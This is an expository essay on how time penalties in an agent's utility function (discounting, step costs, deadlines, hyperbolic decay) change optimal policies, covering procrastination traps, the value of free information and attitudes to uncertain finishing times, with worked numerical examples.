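# How penalising elapsed time in a utility function changes what an agent should do

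## Policies, utility functions and where time can enter them

A time penalty is any part of an agent's utility function that makes the same result worth less when it comes later. Economists, operations researchers and researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards) all use time penalties, usually as a discount factor, a fixed charge per step or a deadline. An agent that maximises expected utility responds to delay only as far as its utility function penalises it. Without a penalty, the agent values a result today and the same result in a thousand years equally. Adding one may lead it to answer sooner, gather less information or take a risk that it would otherwise avoid.

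### Agents, policies and expected utility

An agent is anything that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999), a survey of planning under uncertainty, uses the example of an office robot that fetches mail and coffee. When the robot tries to move to the next room, one time in ten it stays where it is. It can check for mail only in the mailroom, where its sensor misses waiting mail 8% of the time and reports mail when there is none 5% of the time. Each action takes one time step.

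A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history of actions and observations. Unlike a list of actions, it covers what the robot does if the sensor reports no mail or if the corridor move fails twice. Boutilier and colleagues separate the observable history from the full course of events, which may include mail that the sensor missed. The policy can depend only on the observable history, but the quality of the result depends on the full course of events.

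The utility function supplies the measure of quality: it assigns a number to each complete course of events. A policy does not settle which course of events will occur, only how probable each one is, so the agent ranks policies by an average:

EU(π) = Σ Pr(h | π) · U(h)

Here π is the policy, h runs over complete courses of events, and U(h) is the utility of h. If delivered mail is worth 1 and undelivered mail 0, a policy that delivers the mail nine times in ten has an expected utility of 0.9.

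The standard argument for averaging in this way is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) states for probability distributions over histories. The theorem assumes four conditions on preferences. Any two distributions must be comparable, and the preferences must not run in a circle. Mixing two distributions with the same third one must not reverse their order. For any three ranked distributions, some mixture of the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle one. Preferences that meet these conditions rank distributions by the expected value of some utility function, which is unique except for its zero point and unit. The size of a time penalty therefore matters only relative to other differences in utility. A penalty of 0.01 per step with a prize of 1 is equivalent to a penalty of 1 per step with a prize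 of 100.

Utility attaches to whole courses of events because much of what people want from an agent cannot be judged from the state of the world at any single moment. *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* (Haddawy and Hanks, 1998), which calls a complete course of events a chronicle, gives the examples of making something true by noon, keeping it true from noon to midnight, and running errands without wasting fuel. A description of the world at the end would not show whether the agent had done any of these.

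Reinforcement learning usually uses a narrower form of utility, the sum of the rewards an agent receives at each step. Bowling and colleagues show that one can always define the reward for a step as the change in utility when that step extends the history, but the reward may then depend on everything that came before. A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth condition: putting the same step in front of two histories must scale the strength of preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. Deadlines can violate this condition. For example, a rule that mail must not wait more than ten minutes does not reduce to a sum of step-by-step rewards unless the description of the current state includes how long the mail has been waiting. Boutilier and colleagues note that adding such clocks restores the simple form but requires many more states.

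### The same goal with and without a clock

Let T be the number of steps until some condition X first holds, with T = ∞ if it never does. Three everyday ways of asking for X give three utility functions.

| Goal | Utility | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Reach X | 1 if T < ∞, otherwise 0 | Pr(T < ∞) |
| Reach X by noon (D steps away) | 1 if T ≤ D, otherwise 0 | Pr(T ≤ D) |
| Reach X as soon as possible | f(T), where f falls as T grows | E[f(T)] |

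AI planning traditionally stated its problems as goals to reach. Haddawy and Hanks prove that maximising the probability of reaching a goal coincides with maximising expected utility only when utility takes two values, one for every course of events that ends with the goal achieved and one for every other. Such a function gives any two successful plans the same utility, even if one is much slower, and under some conditions an agent that maximises it never acts.

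A goal such as "by noon" gives a deadline utility, which assigns full utility to success before a set time and none to success after it. Success at the first step is no better than success at the last permitted one, and success a minute late is as bad as failure. Under this utility, the best action depends on how much time remains. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give the example of a basketball player, who should shoot from beyond half court only in the final seconds. People often use "deadline" to mean a less strict limit. *Utility-Directed Planning* represents this as a soft deadline, multiplying the value of the goal by a decay function that stays at 1.0 until the deadline and falls afterwards.

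The request "as soon as possible" is incomplete. It requires f to decrease as T grows, but doesn't specify how much chance of success the agent should give up to save a step. The two usual ways to complete it are a discount factor and a step cost. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies utility once for each step of delay, so f(T) = γ^T. A step cost c is a fixed amount that the agent loses at each step, so f(T) = 1 − cT. In one run that Boutilier and colleagues describe, the mail robot collects a reward of 10 at the start and another 10 five steps later, when it has delivered the mail. A step cost of 1 for each of the four working steps reduces the total from 20 to 16. A discount factor of 0.9 with no step cost would instead leave the first reward unchanged and reduce the second to about 5.9.

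To compare the three goals, suppose a quick plan reaches X at step 2 with probability 0.8 and otherwise never reaches it, while a careful plan is certain to reach X at step 10. The careful plan wins under "reach X", 1 to 0.8, and the quick plan wins under a deadline of five steps, 0.8 to 0. Under "as soon as possible", the better plan depends on the discount factor γ. The quick plan wins at γ = 0.9, 0.648 to 0.349, but the careful plan wins at γ = 0.99, 0.904 to 0.784.

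### Preference, interruption and convergence

A formula can include a discount factor for reasons other than a preference for earlier rewards. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with general forms of discounting, lists expressing time preference, handling unknown termination times and making learning more stable as uses of the discount factor γ. These uses call for different values of γ, and confusing them can easily give an agent an unintended time penalty.

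In economics, the discount factor describes an agent's preferences. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Koopmans derived it in 1960 by assuming that agents are impatient and that their preferences depend on relative delays, not calendar dates. Designers of AI systems sometimes want agents to prefer earlier rewards in this way. *IterResearch* (2025), on agents that carry out long research tasks, uses γ = 0.995 to favour a correct answer in 5 steps over one in 20. The preference is mild, since discounting multiplies the reward by about 0.975 over 5 steps and 0.905 over 20.

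The same formula also describes an agent with no impatience that might not survive to finish. Suppose something outside its control stops the process with probability 1 − γ at each step. An agent that needs T steps then gets to the end with probability γ^T, so plain "reach X" in the hazardous world has the same expected utility as discounted "reach X" in a safe one. Dewanto and Gallagher state the general identity that expected total reward up to a random end of this kind equals discounted total reward. Read this way, a discount factor is an estimate that can be checked against breakdown records. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) translates a factor of 0.95 into a mean lifetime of 19 periods. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a much safer case, an industrial process that updates hourly and has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years,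 which gives a factor of about 0.999998.

If the designer's model of the environment already includes the breakdowns, adding a discount factor for them counts them twice. A constant γ fits only a hazard that the agent cannot influence. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that it may misdescribe cases in which termination depends on the state or the agent's actions, as when a robot can choose between a safe corridor and a dangerous staircase.

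Often, though, γ is included for mathematical reasons. A policy that earns 1 per step for ever and a policy that earns 2 per step for ever both have an infinite total, so comparing totals cannot rank them. With γ = 0.99 the totals are 100 and 200. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a γ below 1 also makes the standard update for estimating values a contraction, meaning that each pass brings any two sets of estimates closer together, and repeated passes settle on a single answer. Practitioners therefore treat γ as a setting to tune. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that lowering it generally makes training with neural networks more stable, even when the objective has no discounting.

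*Economic Model Predictive Control* says that bounded sums are an unsatisfactory justification for the discount factor, because they do not explain what the factor means. A partial defence, which Dewanto and Gallagher explain, is that in a problem with finitely many states and actions, some policy remains optimal for every γ from a certain threshold up to 1. A discount factor above the threshold therefore does not harm the choice of policy. The threshold varies by problem, and a designer who does not know it may choose a factor below it.

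Whether a discount of this kind changes behaviour also depends on when the task ends. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, analyse this for tasks that give a reward of 1 at the end of an episode if the agent has succeeded and 0 if it has not. When every episode lasts exactly H steps, the discounted return is γ^H times the probability of success, so every policy's return shrinks by the same factor and the best policy stays the same. When the episode stops as soon as the agent succeeds or fails, at a step T that can vary, the return is the expected value of γ^T, with failures counted as 0. Earlier success then scores higher, whether or not the designer wanted that.

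With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a limit of 100 steps, success at the last step counts for only 0.37 as much as immediate success. Adalat and colleagues show that a discount factor of at least (1 − ξ)^(1/H), where H is the step limit, keeps the gap between discounted return and success probability within ξ. For a gap of 0.01 over 100 steps, γ must be about 0.9999. A designer who wants the undiscounted probability of success can set γ = 1, which is harmless here because the episode is finite and the total reward therefore stays finite without discounting.

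### A yes/no question with noisy checks

We can compare penalties using a small example. An agent must answer a yes/no question, with both answers equally likely at the start. At each step it can either answer, which takes no time and ends the task, or make a check, which takes one step. Each check points to the true answer 70% of the time, and the errors of different checks are independent. (The mail robot's sensor works the same way, except that its two kinds of error have different rates.) A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

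A policy for this problem specifies, for every possible record of checks, whether to answer yes, answer no or check again. Before any time penalty, the expected utility is 0.5 for answering at once, 0.7 for checking once and following the result, and 0.784 for checking three times and following the majority.

By Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, each check that points to yes multiplies the odds of yes by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each check that points to no divides them by the same amount. Opposite checks cancel. All that matters for the agent's belief is the lead k, the number of checks for the favoured answer minus the number against it, and the probability that the favoured answer is right is

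p(k) = 0.7^k / (0.7^k + 0.3^k)

| Lead k | Odds for the favoured answer | Probability that it is right | Gain over the previous lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | – |
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 5.4 to 1 | 0.845 | 0.145 |
| 3 | 12.7 to 1 | 0.927 | 0.082 |
| 4 | 29.6 to 1 | 0.967 | 0.040 |

The gains shrink, but the probability never reaches 1, so a longer lead always improves the answer a little. Each check can lengthen or shorten the lead. From a lead of 1, the next check raises it to 2 with probability 0.58 and reduces it to 0 with probability 0.42.

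Time enters through N, the number of checks the agent makes before it answers. With no time penalty, a right answer is worth 1 whatever N is. With a deadline D, it is worth 1 if N ≤ D and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor γ, a right answer is worth γ^N and a wrong one is still worth 0. With a step cost c, a right answer is worth 1 − cN and a wrong one −cN, so a wrong answer also gets worse with delay. The agent collects at most one prize, so γ isn't needed to keep an infinite sum finite and can only represent a real preference for speed or a real chance of interruption. The records "yes, yes" and "yes, no, yes, yes" both leave the agent 84.5% sure of yes, but with γ = 0.9 a right answer is worth 0.81 after the first record and about 0.66 after the second.

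## How a goal without a time term can lead an agent never to finish

In the yes/no question, a longer lead always improves the answer a little, and without a time penalty the extra checks don't reduce utility. So an agent that maximises expected utility may have no reason to answer at any particular step. The same fault occurs in a simpler problem with no uncertainty.

### An agent that never switches

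Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, considers an agent with two actions, a and b. The agent receives nothing while it chooses a. When it first chooses b, at cycle k (his word for a step), it receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k. This reward is 0 at cycle 1, 0.5 at cycle 2, 0.9 at cycle 10 and 0.99 at cycle 100.

An agent that lives for m cycles should switch at the last one, k = m, because each extra cycle of waiting raises the reward by 1/(k(k + 1)), which shrinks quickly but is always positive. An agent with 1,000 cycles to live, for example, should switch at cycle 1,000. As m grows without limit, so does the best k, and in the limit an agent that follows this pattern never switches. It earns 0, even though it could have earned a reward arbitrarily close to 1 by switching late enough.

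The problem is that no available policy maximises utility. Switching at cycle k gives less than 1, and never switching gives 0. The least upper bound of these utilities is 1, but no policy attains it. The least upper bound is the smallest number that none of the utilities exceeds. The agent's preferences are still coherent. Its utility function ranks any two policies, and the preferences can meet all the conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. That theorem guarantees a ranking, but a ranking of infinitely many policies need not include a best one.

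No policy attains the bound, because utility is discontinuous at infinity. The later the agent switches, the closer its utility comes to 1, but the limit of these policies, never switching, has utility 0. If the designer had given never switching a utility of 1, it would attain the bound and the agent would be right to wait.

An agent that plans step by step naturally arrives at the worst policy. At each cycle k, it compares the value of switching now, (k − 1)/k, with what it could still get by waiting, which can be arbitrarily close to 1. The agent is therefore caught in a procrastination trap, in which waiting one more step always looks better, so it never acts.

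The agent could settle for a utility close to the bound. Switching at cycle 100 falls short by only 0.01, and switching at cycle 1,000 by 0.001. But the utility function does not specify an acceptable shortfall, and at cycle 100 it still ranks waiting above switching. To switch then, the agent would have to keep to a plan it no longer preferred.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes a version with repeated rewards under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". After every √l consecutive days of work, the agent can take l days of holiday, earning 1 for each day of holiday and 0 for each day of work. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and then take 100 days off. Alternating two days of work with four days of holiday would earn only 72. A longer lifetime justifies a longer initial stretch of work, and with an unlimited lifetime the agent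 works for ever and earns nothing. Good policies for an unlimited lifetime exist in this case, such as the alternating plan, which gives a holiday on two days out of three for ever. The agent instead follows the limit of the best finite plans, which is to work for ever.

### Indifference to delay

In both of Hutter's examples, the agent strictly prefers to delay because delay improves the result. Under the plain goal "reach X", the agent is indifferent between early and late success. Many policies attain the maximum utility of 1, but never finishing has utility 0.

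Indifference can still lead to endless delay, depending on how the agent breaks ties. Suppose it can reach X at any step by pressing a button. Pressing now is worth 1, and waiting is also worth 1, because the agent can press later. If it waits whenever the two are equal, it will wait at every step and get 0.

An agent judged by its average reward over an unlimited lifetime is similarly indifferent to finite delays. As Hutter points out, changing a finite number of rewards does not change this average. An agent that wastes its first million cycles and then acts optimally can have the same average as one that acts optimally from the start.

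If an agent can collect the same prize at any step, even a tiny time penalty, such as a discount factor of γ = 0.999999, makes collecting it at the first step the only optimal choice. If waiting improves the result, the penalty must outweigh the improvement to prevent delay.

### Variants of the trap

The usual illustration of a procrastination trap is a button that the agent can press once, for a prize that depends on how long it has waited. If the prize after t steps is t, utility has no upper bound, but setting a bound does not by itself remove the trap. With a prize of 1 − (1/2)^t, the agent can get 0.5 after one step, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. Waiting another step always raises the prize, even though it never exceeds 1.

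The agent may keep waiting even when each step lowers its utility. Suppose pressing after t steps yields a prize of 2t, and each step of waiting subtracts 1. Pressing after 10 steps yields a net gain of 10, and pressing after 100 steps yields 100, so waiting longer always looks better. An agent that has waited 100 steps without pressing has lost 100 and received nothing. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), a paper on decision-theoretic weaknesses that advanced AI systems might have, describes a similar case in which an agent can either tap a reservoir or maintain it for another step. An agent that believes in an infinite horizon never taps it and keeps sacrificing utility to maintain it.

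An agent starts with winnings of 1 and may toss a fair coin as often as it likes. Heads triples the winnings, and tails ends the game with nothing. Each toss multiplies expected winnings by 1.5, so a plan to stop after ten tosses has an expected value of about 57.7, although the chance of keeping anything is only 1 in 1,024. Planning one more toss always raises the expected value, but an agent that never stops is certain to lose everything, usually within a few tosses. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* describes a version in which the agent also loses k if tails comes up on turn k, so never stopping is worse than never playing.

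The same fault can arise without any waiting. If an agent will receive as much utility as the number it names, there is no best number to name. Waiting is a common way for an agent to get an endless list of options, each better than the last.

When utility is unbounded, an agent can partly avoid this problem by randomising when it stops. If the prize for pressing at step t is t, the agent can press at step 2 with probability 1/2, at step 4 with probability 1/4, at step 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. It is certain to press eventually, and has a three in four chance of pressing by step 4. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. A rule that presses one step later in every case gets a larger prize, but its expected utility is also infinite, so comparing expected utilities doesn't show that the later rule is better. With a bounded prize such as 1 − (1/2)^t,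 randomising doesn't help, because an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1.

### Finite lifetimes and resources

No real agent has unlimited time or resources. Hutter himself writes in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which contains the earliest version of his lazy-agent argument, that a system's lifetime is in practice always finite. An agent that knows its last possible step has finitely many times at which to stop, so one of them must be at least as good as all the others.

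A finite lifetime stops an agent from delaying forever, but the agent may still delay too long to be useful to anyone waiting for the result. In the example with reward (k − 1)/k, an agent with a lifetime of a million cycles switches at cycle 1,000,000. It gains less than 0.01 by waiting 999,900 cycles longer than if it had switched at cycle 100. Hutter mentions 2^(2^16) cycles, a number with nearly 20,000 digits, as a lifetime that a designer might fix for a general-purpose agent, and he leaves open whether the exact choice matters. In the same example, an agent with that lifetime would wait until the last cycle. Looking only a fixed number of cycles ahead does not solve the problem either, because the agent can revise its plan and postpone again at each new cycle.

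The agent may not know how long it will run. Hutter observes that people often decide this by looking at the quality of a system's output. An agent that models this possibility has a reason to hurry, because it may be stopped before it receives a later reward. A constant chance of interruption at each step has the same effect as a discount factor.

Uncertainty about survival does not always remove the trap, however. Suppose the agent believes that its chance of lasting to cycle k is (1 + 1/k)/2, which starts at 1 and falls towards one half. Its expected utility from switching at cycle k is then

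(1 + 1/k)/2 · (k − 1)/k = (1 − 1/k²)/2

This still rises at every cycle, towards a bound of 0.5 that it never reaches. Delay always increases the risk of interruption, but the agent gives a probability of one half to living for ever, and each further cycle adds too little risk to offset the improvement in the reward.

### Free information never lowers expected utility

With the yes/no question, the agent gathers information, whereas with the button it only watches a prize grow. A well-known theorem implies that the agent should never turn down a free check. Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent with coherent preferences always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it, and that Hosiasson had anticipated the argument in 1931. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s,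 in a note published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990) with a preamble that presents the theorem as a reason to keep making new observations.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short proof. An agent can choose an act A now, or first see the result e of a free experiment. Let g(e, A) be the contribution to the expected utility of A from the cases in which the result is e. The two options are worth:

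- Acting now: max over A of Σ g(e, A), summed over the results e
- Observing first: Σ max over A of g(e, A), summed over the results e

An agent that acts now must choose a single act without knowing what it would observe. If it observes first, it can choose the best act for each result, so its expected utility is never lower, and is strictly higher unless one act is best whatever the result.

In the yes/no question, a first check that returns "yes" adds 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 to the expected utility of answering yes and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to that of answering no. A result of "no" swaps these amounts. Answering now therefore has an expected utility of 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5, while checking first and then following the result has 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.7. The difference of 0.2 is the value of information, the gain in expected utility from observing something before acting.

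Skyrms notes that the theorem requires that the experiment not change the state of the world or the available acts in any relevant way. He illustrates this with a comedy film in which a man who must keep a match dry says he has lit it to make sure. The theorem also requires that the agent expect to revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) cites work by Hirshleifer showing that acquiring information can reduce welfare because of how other people respond.

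The agent must also be free to ignore the result. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) traces the classical guarantee to this freedom. It shows that free information can harm agents that have to act on it, if they use a range of probabilities and judge each act by its lowest expected value. A similar loss can arise in the yes/no question. An agent with a lead of 2 is 84.5% sure of its answer, but if it had to follow the next check, its chance of being right would fall to 70%.

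The yes/no question as it stands meets all these conditions, so a free check never lowers expected utility. A single check may add nothing. After one more check, an agent with a lead of 2 will have a lead of 1 or 3, and will give the same answer either way. Three more checks do help, because with probability 0.076 they all go against the favoured answer, which leaves the other answer ahead and 70% likely to be right. Switching answers in those cases raises the agent's overall chance of being right from 0.845 to 0.875.

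A stopping rule is the part of a policy that determines when the agent stops gathering information and acts. For every such rule, the same construction gives a strictly better one with more checks. If the original rule has the agent answer when one answer leads by k checks, the new rule has it make k + 1 more checks first and change its answer only if all of them point the other way. This happens with positive probability however large k is, and changing the answer then raises the chance of being right from 0.3 to 0.7.

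Without a time penalty, the yes/no question has the same fault as Hutter's example. The agent can bring its expected utility as close to 1 as it likes by holding out for a longer lead before answering, but if it checks forever, it never answers and gets 0. Similar reasoning can keep an agent re-checking a task it has already finished.

### How strong the penalty must be

With a discount factor γ, switching at cycle k in Hutter's first example has a value of γ^k · (k − 1)/k. At γ = 0.9 this is 0.486 for k = 3, 0.492 for k = 4 and 0.472 for k = 5, so the agent switches at cycle 4. Waiting one more cycle increases this value only while k² is less than 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 that limit is 100, so switching at cycle 10 or cycle 11 gives the same highest value, 0.814.

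With a penalty of c per step, the agent similarly waits at cycle k only while the reward gained from another cycle, 1/(k(k + 1)), is larger than c. If c = 0.01, it switches at cycle 10.

Whether a given penalty is enough depends on how fast the prize grows:

| Prize for stopping at step t | Upper bound with no penalty | Best step with γ = 0.9 | Best step with c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (t − 1)/t | 1 | 4 | 3 |
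| 1 − (1/2)^t | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| t | none | 9 or 10 | none |
| 2^t | none | none | none |

If the prize doubles at each step, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 still never stops, because the discounted prize at step t is 1.8^t, which grows without limit. Only a factor below 0.5 would make the agent stop as soon as it could, and at exactly 0.5 it would be indifferent about when to stop. If the prize at step t is t, any discount factor below 1 is enough to make the agent stop, as is a penalty of more than 1 per step.

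For prizes that are known in advance, a simple condition is sufficient. Let u(t) be the prize for stopping at step t, let never stopping be worth 0, and suppose that at least one step offers a positive prize. A best step exists if

γ^t · u(t) → 0 as t → ∞

If some step has a positive discounted prize, all prizes beyond some later step are smaller, because discounted prizes tend to zero. That leaves only finitely many steps that could be best, so one of them must be. With a step cost, the matching condition is that u(t) − ct falls without limit as t grows, which is true if the prize grows in the long run by some fixed amount less than c per step. Never stopping is then the worst option, because its costs are unlimited.

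If the prize is bounded, every discount factor below 1 and every positive step cost satisfy these conditions. A utility that falls with delay may still fail them. For example, the multiplier (1 + 1/k)/2, which was the survival probability in the earlier example, falls at every cycle without approaching zero, so the trap remains. A deadline always removes the trap for known prizes because it leaves finitely many steps, although with the prizes in the table the best step is then the last one permitted.

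With random prizes, the trap can remain even when the winnings are certain to fall to zero eventually. This happens in the coin game, even without a discount, because tails is certain to come up at some point but rare long runs of heads bring enormous prizes. Optimal stopping theory, the mathematics of when to stop a random process, gives an additional condition that is sufficient here: the largest discounted prize ever on offer must have a finite expected value. In the coin game this requires γ below 2/3. At γ = 0.9, each planned toss still multiplies the expected discounted winnings by 1.35.

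A penalty that removes the trap may still allow a very long delay. In Hutter's first example, the best cycle is the smallest whole number that is at least 1/√(1 − γ), which is 32 for γ = 0.999 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999999. Unlike problems with finitely many states and actions, this example has no value of γ above which the same policy stays optimal, because the prize depends on the cycle number, which makes the number of possible states unlimited. As γ approaches 1, the best cycle grows without limit and the trap returns. Hutter concludes that the designer has to fix γ below 1 in advance, and raises the question of how to choose it.

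The yes/no question has a bounded reward, so any discount factor below 1 or any positive penalty per step gives it a best stopping rule. Answering immediately gives at least an even chance of being right, while at γ = 0.9 a certain right answer seven checks later is worth only 0.478 times as much as one now. As a rough limit, then, the agent should never commit to seven more checks whatever they show. With a penalty of 0.01 per step instead, the same argument rules out committing to 51 more.

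## The forms a time penalty takes and how each ranks the same plans

A discount factor and a step cost both give the yes/no question a best stopping rule, but they can rank the same two plans differently, and a deadline can give a different ranking from either. The three penalties differ in how the utility lost to one more step changes as the delay grows. This determines whether an agent prefers a known finishing time or a gamble on finishing early.

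### Four formulas

Besides step costs, discount factors and deadlines, there is a fourth common form, hyperbolic decay, in which each further step removes a smaller share of the value. For a success that is worth 1 and comes at step T, the four forms are:

| Form | Value of success at step T | What one more step costs |
|---|---|---|
| Step cost | 1 − cT | c, at any step |
| Exponential decay | γ^T | a fixed share of the remaining value |
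| Hyperbolic decay | 1/(1 + kT) | a shrinking share of the remaining value |
| Deadline | 1 if T ≤ D, otherwise 0 | nothing, except at step D, when it costs everything |

A constant discount factor produces exponential decay. In hyperbolic decay, k sets how steep the curve is at the start. With k = 0.2, the first step of delay removes 17% of the value, but the step from 10 to 11 removes only 6% of what remains. Economists use hyperbolic curves to describe people, who often seem less impatient about distant dates. *Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries* (Pan, 2022) also gives a quasi-hyperbolic form, which multiplies every delayed reward by a constant β on top of exponential decay. Both the hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic forms can make an agent change its mind as a reward draws nearer.

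*Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 1997) sorts time penalties by the situations that call for them. In an urgency context, the penalty grows throughout the delay, as when a patient is bleeding into the abdomen. In a deadline context, the penalty is small or zero up to some point and large after it. Step costs, exponential decay and hyperbolic decay all describe urgency.

Horvitz and Seiver add the common case of an uncertain deadline, which they represent as a probability distribution. This case connects the four formulas, because finishing at step T is then worth the probability that the deadline has not passed. A deadline that is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 50 steps gives 1 − 0.02T, the value of success under a step cost of 0.02. A deadline with a constant 10% chance of arriving at each step gives 0.9^T. Hyperbolic decay results when the deadline arrives at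 a constant rate that the agent does not know. The longer the agent goes without reaching the deadline, the more likely the rate is to be low, so each further step seems less dangerous. If the agent's uncertainty about the rate follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the result is exactly 1/(1 + kT).

### Three plans under each form

Consider three plans for the same task. Plan A is certain to succeed at step 10. Plan B succeeds at step 1 or step 19, with equal chances. Plan C ends at step 4, succeeding with probability 0.8 and otherwise failing. Failure is worth 0. With no time penalty, success is worth 1, so A and B are both worth 1 and C is worth 0.8.

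| Penalty | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step cost, c = 0.02 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.720 | A and B |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.518 | 0.525 | C, narrowly |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.521 | 0.444 | B |
| Deadline, D = 12 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | A |

Exponential decay gives plan B a value of (0.9 + 0.9^19)/2 = (0.900 + 0.135)/2 = 0.518 and plan C a value of 0.8 × 0.9^4 = 0.525. The step cost gives C a value of 0.8 − 0.08 = 0.72, because the penalty for four steps applies whether or not the agent succeeds. If a failing agent kept trying until step 50, C's value under the step cost would be only 0.536. C's other three values would stay the same, because those formulas assign 0 to failure at any step.

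The ranking also depends on the size of the penalty. Under exponential decay, C is the best plan when γ is between about 0.89 and 0.94, and B is best on either side of that range. A is never best, because B is worth more at every γ between 0 and 1. Under a step cost, A and B tie at every c, and C is worth more than both when c exceeds 1/30. When c exceeds 0.2, all three plans are worth less than giving up at once. Exponential decay cannot have this effect, because it shrinks a prize but never makes its value negative. With a deadline of 8 steps, C is worth 0.8, B is worth 0.5 and A is worth 0.

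Horvitz and Seiver measure the urgency of acting by the expected cost of delayed action. This is the expected utility of the best action now minus that of the best action after a given delay, which may be a different action. They applied it to decisions about transporting trauma patients and used it in Vista to choose which information to display first.

In the example, suppose the agent delays starting its chosen plan. With a deadline at step 12, a two-step delay doesn't lower utility, because A still finishes in time. A three-step delay rules out A and lowers utility by 0.2, because the best remaining plan is C. A nine-step delay also rules out C and lowers utility by 0.5. Under exponential decay with γ = 0.9, even one step of delay lowers utility by 0.052, a tenth of the best plan's value. Under the step cost, each step of delay lowers utility by 0.02.

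### Attitudes to an uncertain finishing time

Plans A and B both finish at step 10 on average, so the choice between them depends only on the agent's attitude to uncertainty about time. Economists call a plan like B, with a fixed prize and a random arrival date, a time lottery. An agent is risk-seeking over completion time if it prefers B to A, risk-averse if it prefers A, and risk-neutral if it is indifferent.

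Under exponential decay with γ = 0.9, finishing at step 1 instead of step 10 gains 0.551, while finishing at step 19 instead of step 10 loses only 0.214. The curve is convex, meaning that it falls steeply at first and then flattens, so an even bet between nine steps early and nine steps late is attractive. The same is true of any even bet between s steps early and s steps late around a step t:

(γ^(t−s) + γ^(t+s))/2 = γ^t · (γ^(−s) + γ^s)/2

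The last factor is the average of a number and its reciprocal, so it exceeds 1 unless both are 1. For plan B it is 1.48. An agent with γ = 0.9 values B as highly as a guaranteed finish at about step 6.3, and one with hyperbolic decay at k = 0.2 as highly as a guaranteed finish at step 4.6.

The general rule comes from Jensen's inequality. If f is convex, its average value, E[f(T)], is at least its value at the average time, f(E[T]). If f is concave, meaning that it falls more and more steeply, E[f(T)] is at most f(E[T]). Pan states that an agent that maximises expected utility favours the certain date in every time lottery exactly when its utility is concave in time, and the random date in every one exactly when its utility is convex.

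A linear cost lies between the two. Since E[1 − cT] = 1 − cE[T], an agent with a step cost considers only the average finishing time. It is indifferent between plan A and a plan that finishes at step 1 with probability 0.99 and at step 901 with probability 0.01. Exponential decay with γ = 0.9 values that plan at 0.891, far above A, because finishing at step 901 is worth little more than never finishing. So if two checks take the same average time and give equally useful results, an agent with a linear cost is indifferent between them, while an agent with exponential decay prefers the one whose duration varies more.

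Under a deadline, the agent maximises its chance of finishing on time. Because this penalty is neither convex nor concave overall, the agent's attitude to risk depends on when the deadline falls. If it falls at step 12, plan A is safe and the agent avoids B. If it falls at step 8, plan A is certain to be late, so the agent gambles on B.

An agent still prefers to gamble on when a reward arrives if γ is read as a chance of interruption. *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025) proves this for a reward that arrives either one step before or one step after step n. If q is the chance of surviving each step, an even bet between the two dates is worth q^(n−1)(1 − q)²/2 more than a reward fixed at step n, and this difference is positive for every q between 0 and 1.

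A designer can make an agent risk-averse with an accelerating penalty, such as f(T) = 1 − (T/20)², which gives A a value of 0.75 and B about 0.55. But a concave function that falls at all must eventually drop below zero, as this one does after step 20. So a multiplier that falls at some point but always stays between 0 and 1 cannot make an agent risk-averse in every time lottery.

### How people choose between time lotteries

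Economists use exponential discounting to describe how people choose as well as to advise them, so experiments can test its prediction that people prefer random dates to certain ones. Pan reports that Chesson and Viscusi first noticed this prediction in 2003, and most of the business owners and managers in their survey did choose the uncertain date. Later experiments mostly contradicted the prediction. In *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience* (2020), DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues paid participants according to their choices and found that almost all of them violated it.

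In the main experiment of Berman and Kirstein's *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021), 196 participants each made five choices between options with the same prize and the same average delay. The five questions came in two versions, with different delays and amounts. Across the ten questions, the share who chose the less uncertain date ranged from 37% to 73% and was above half in seven.

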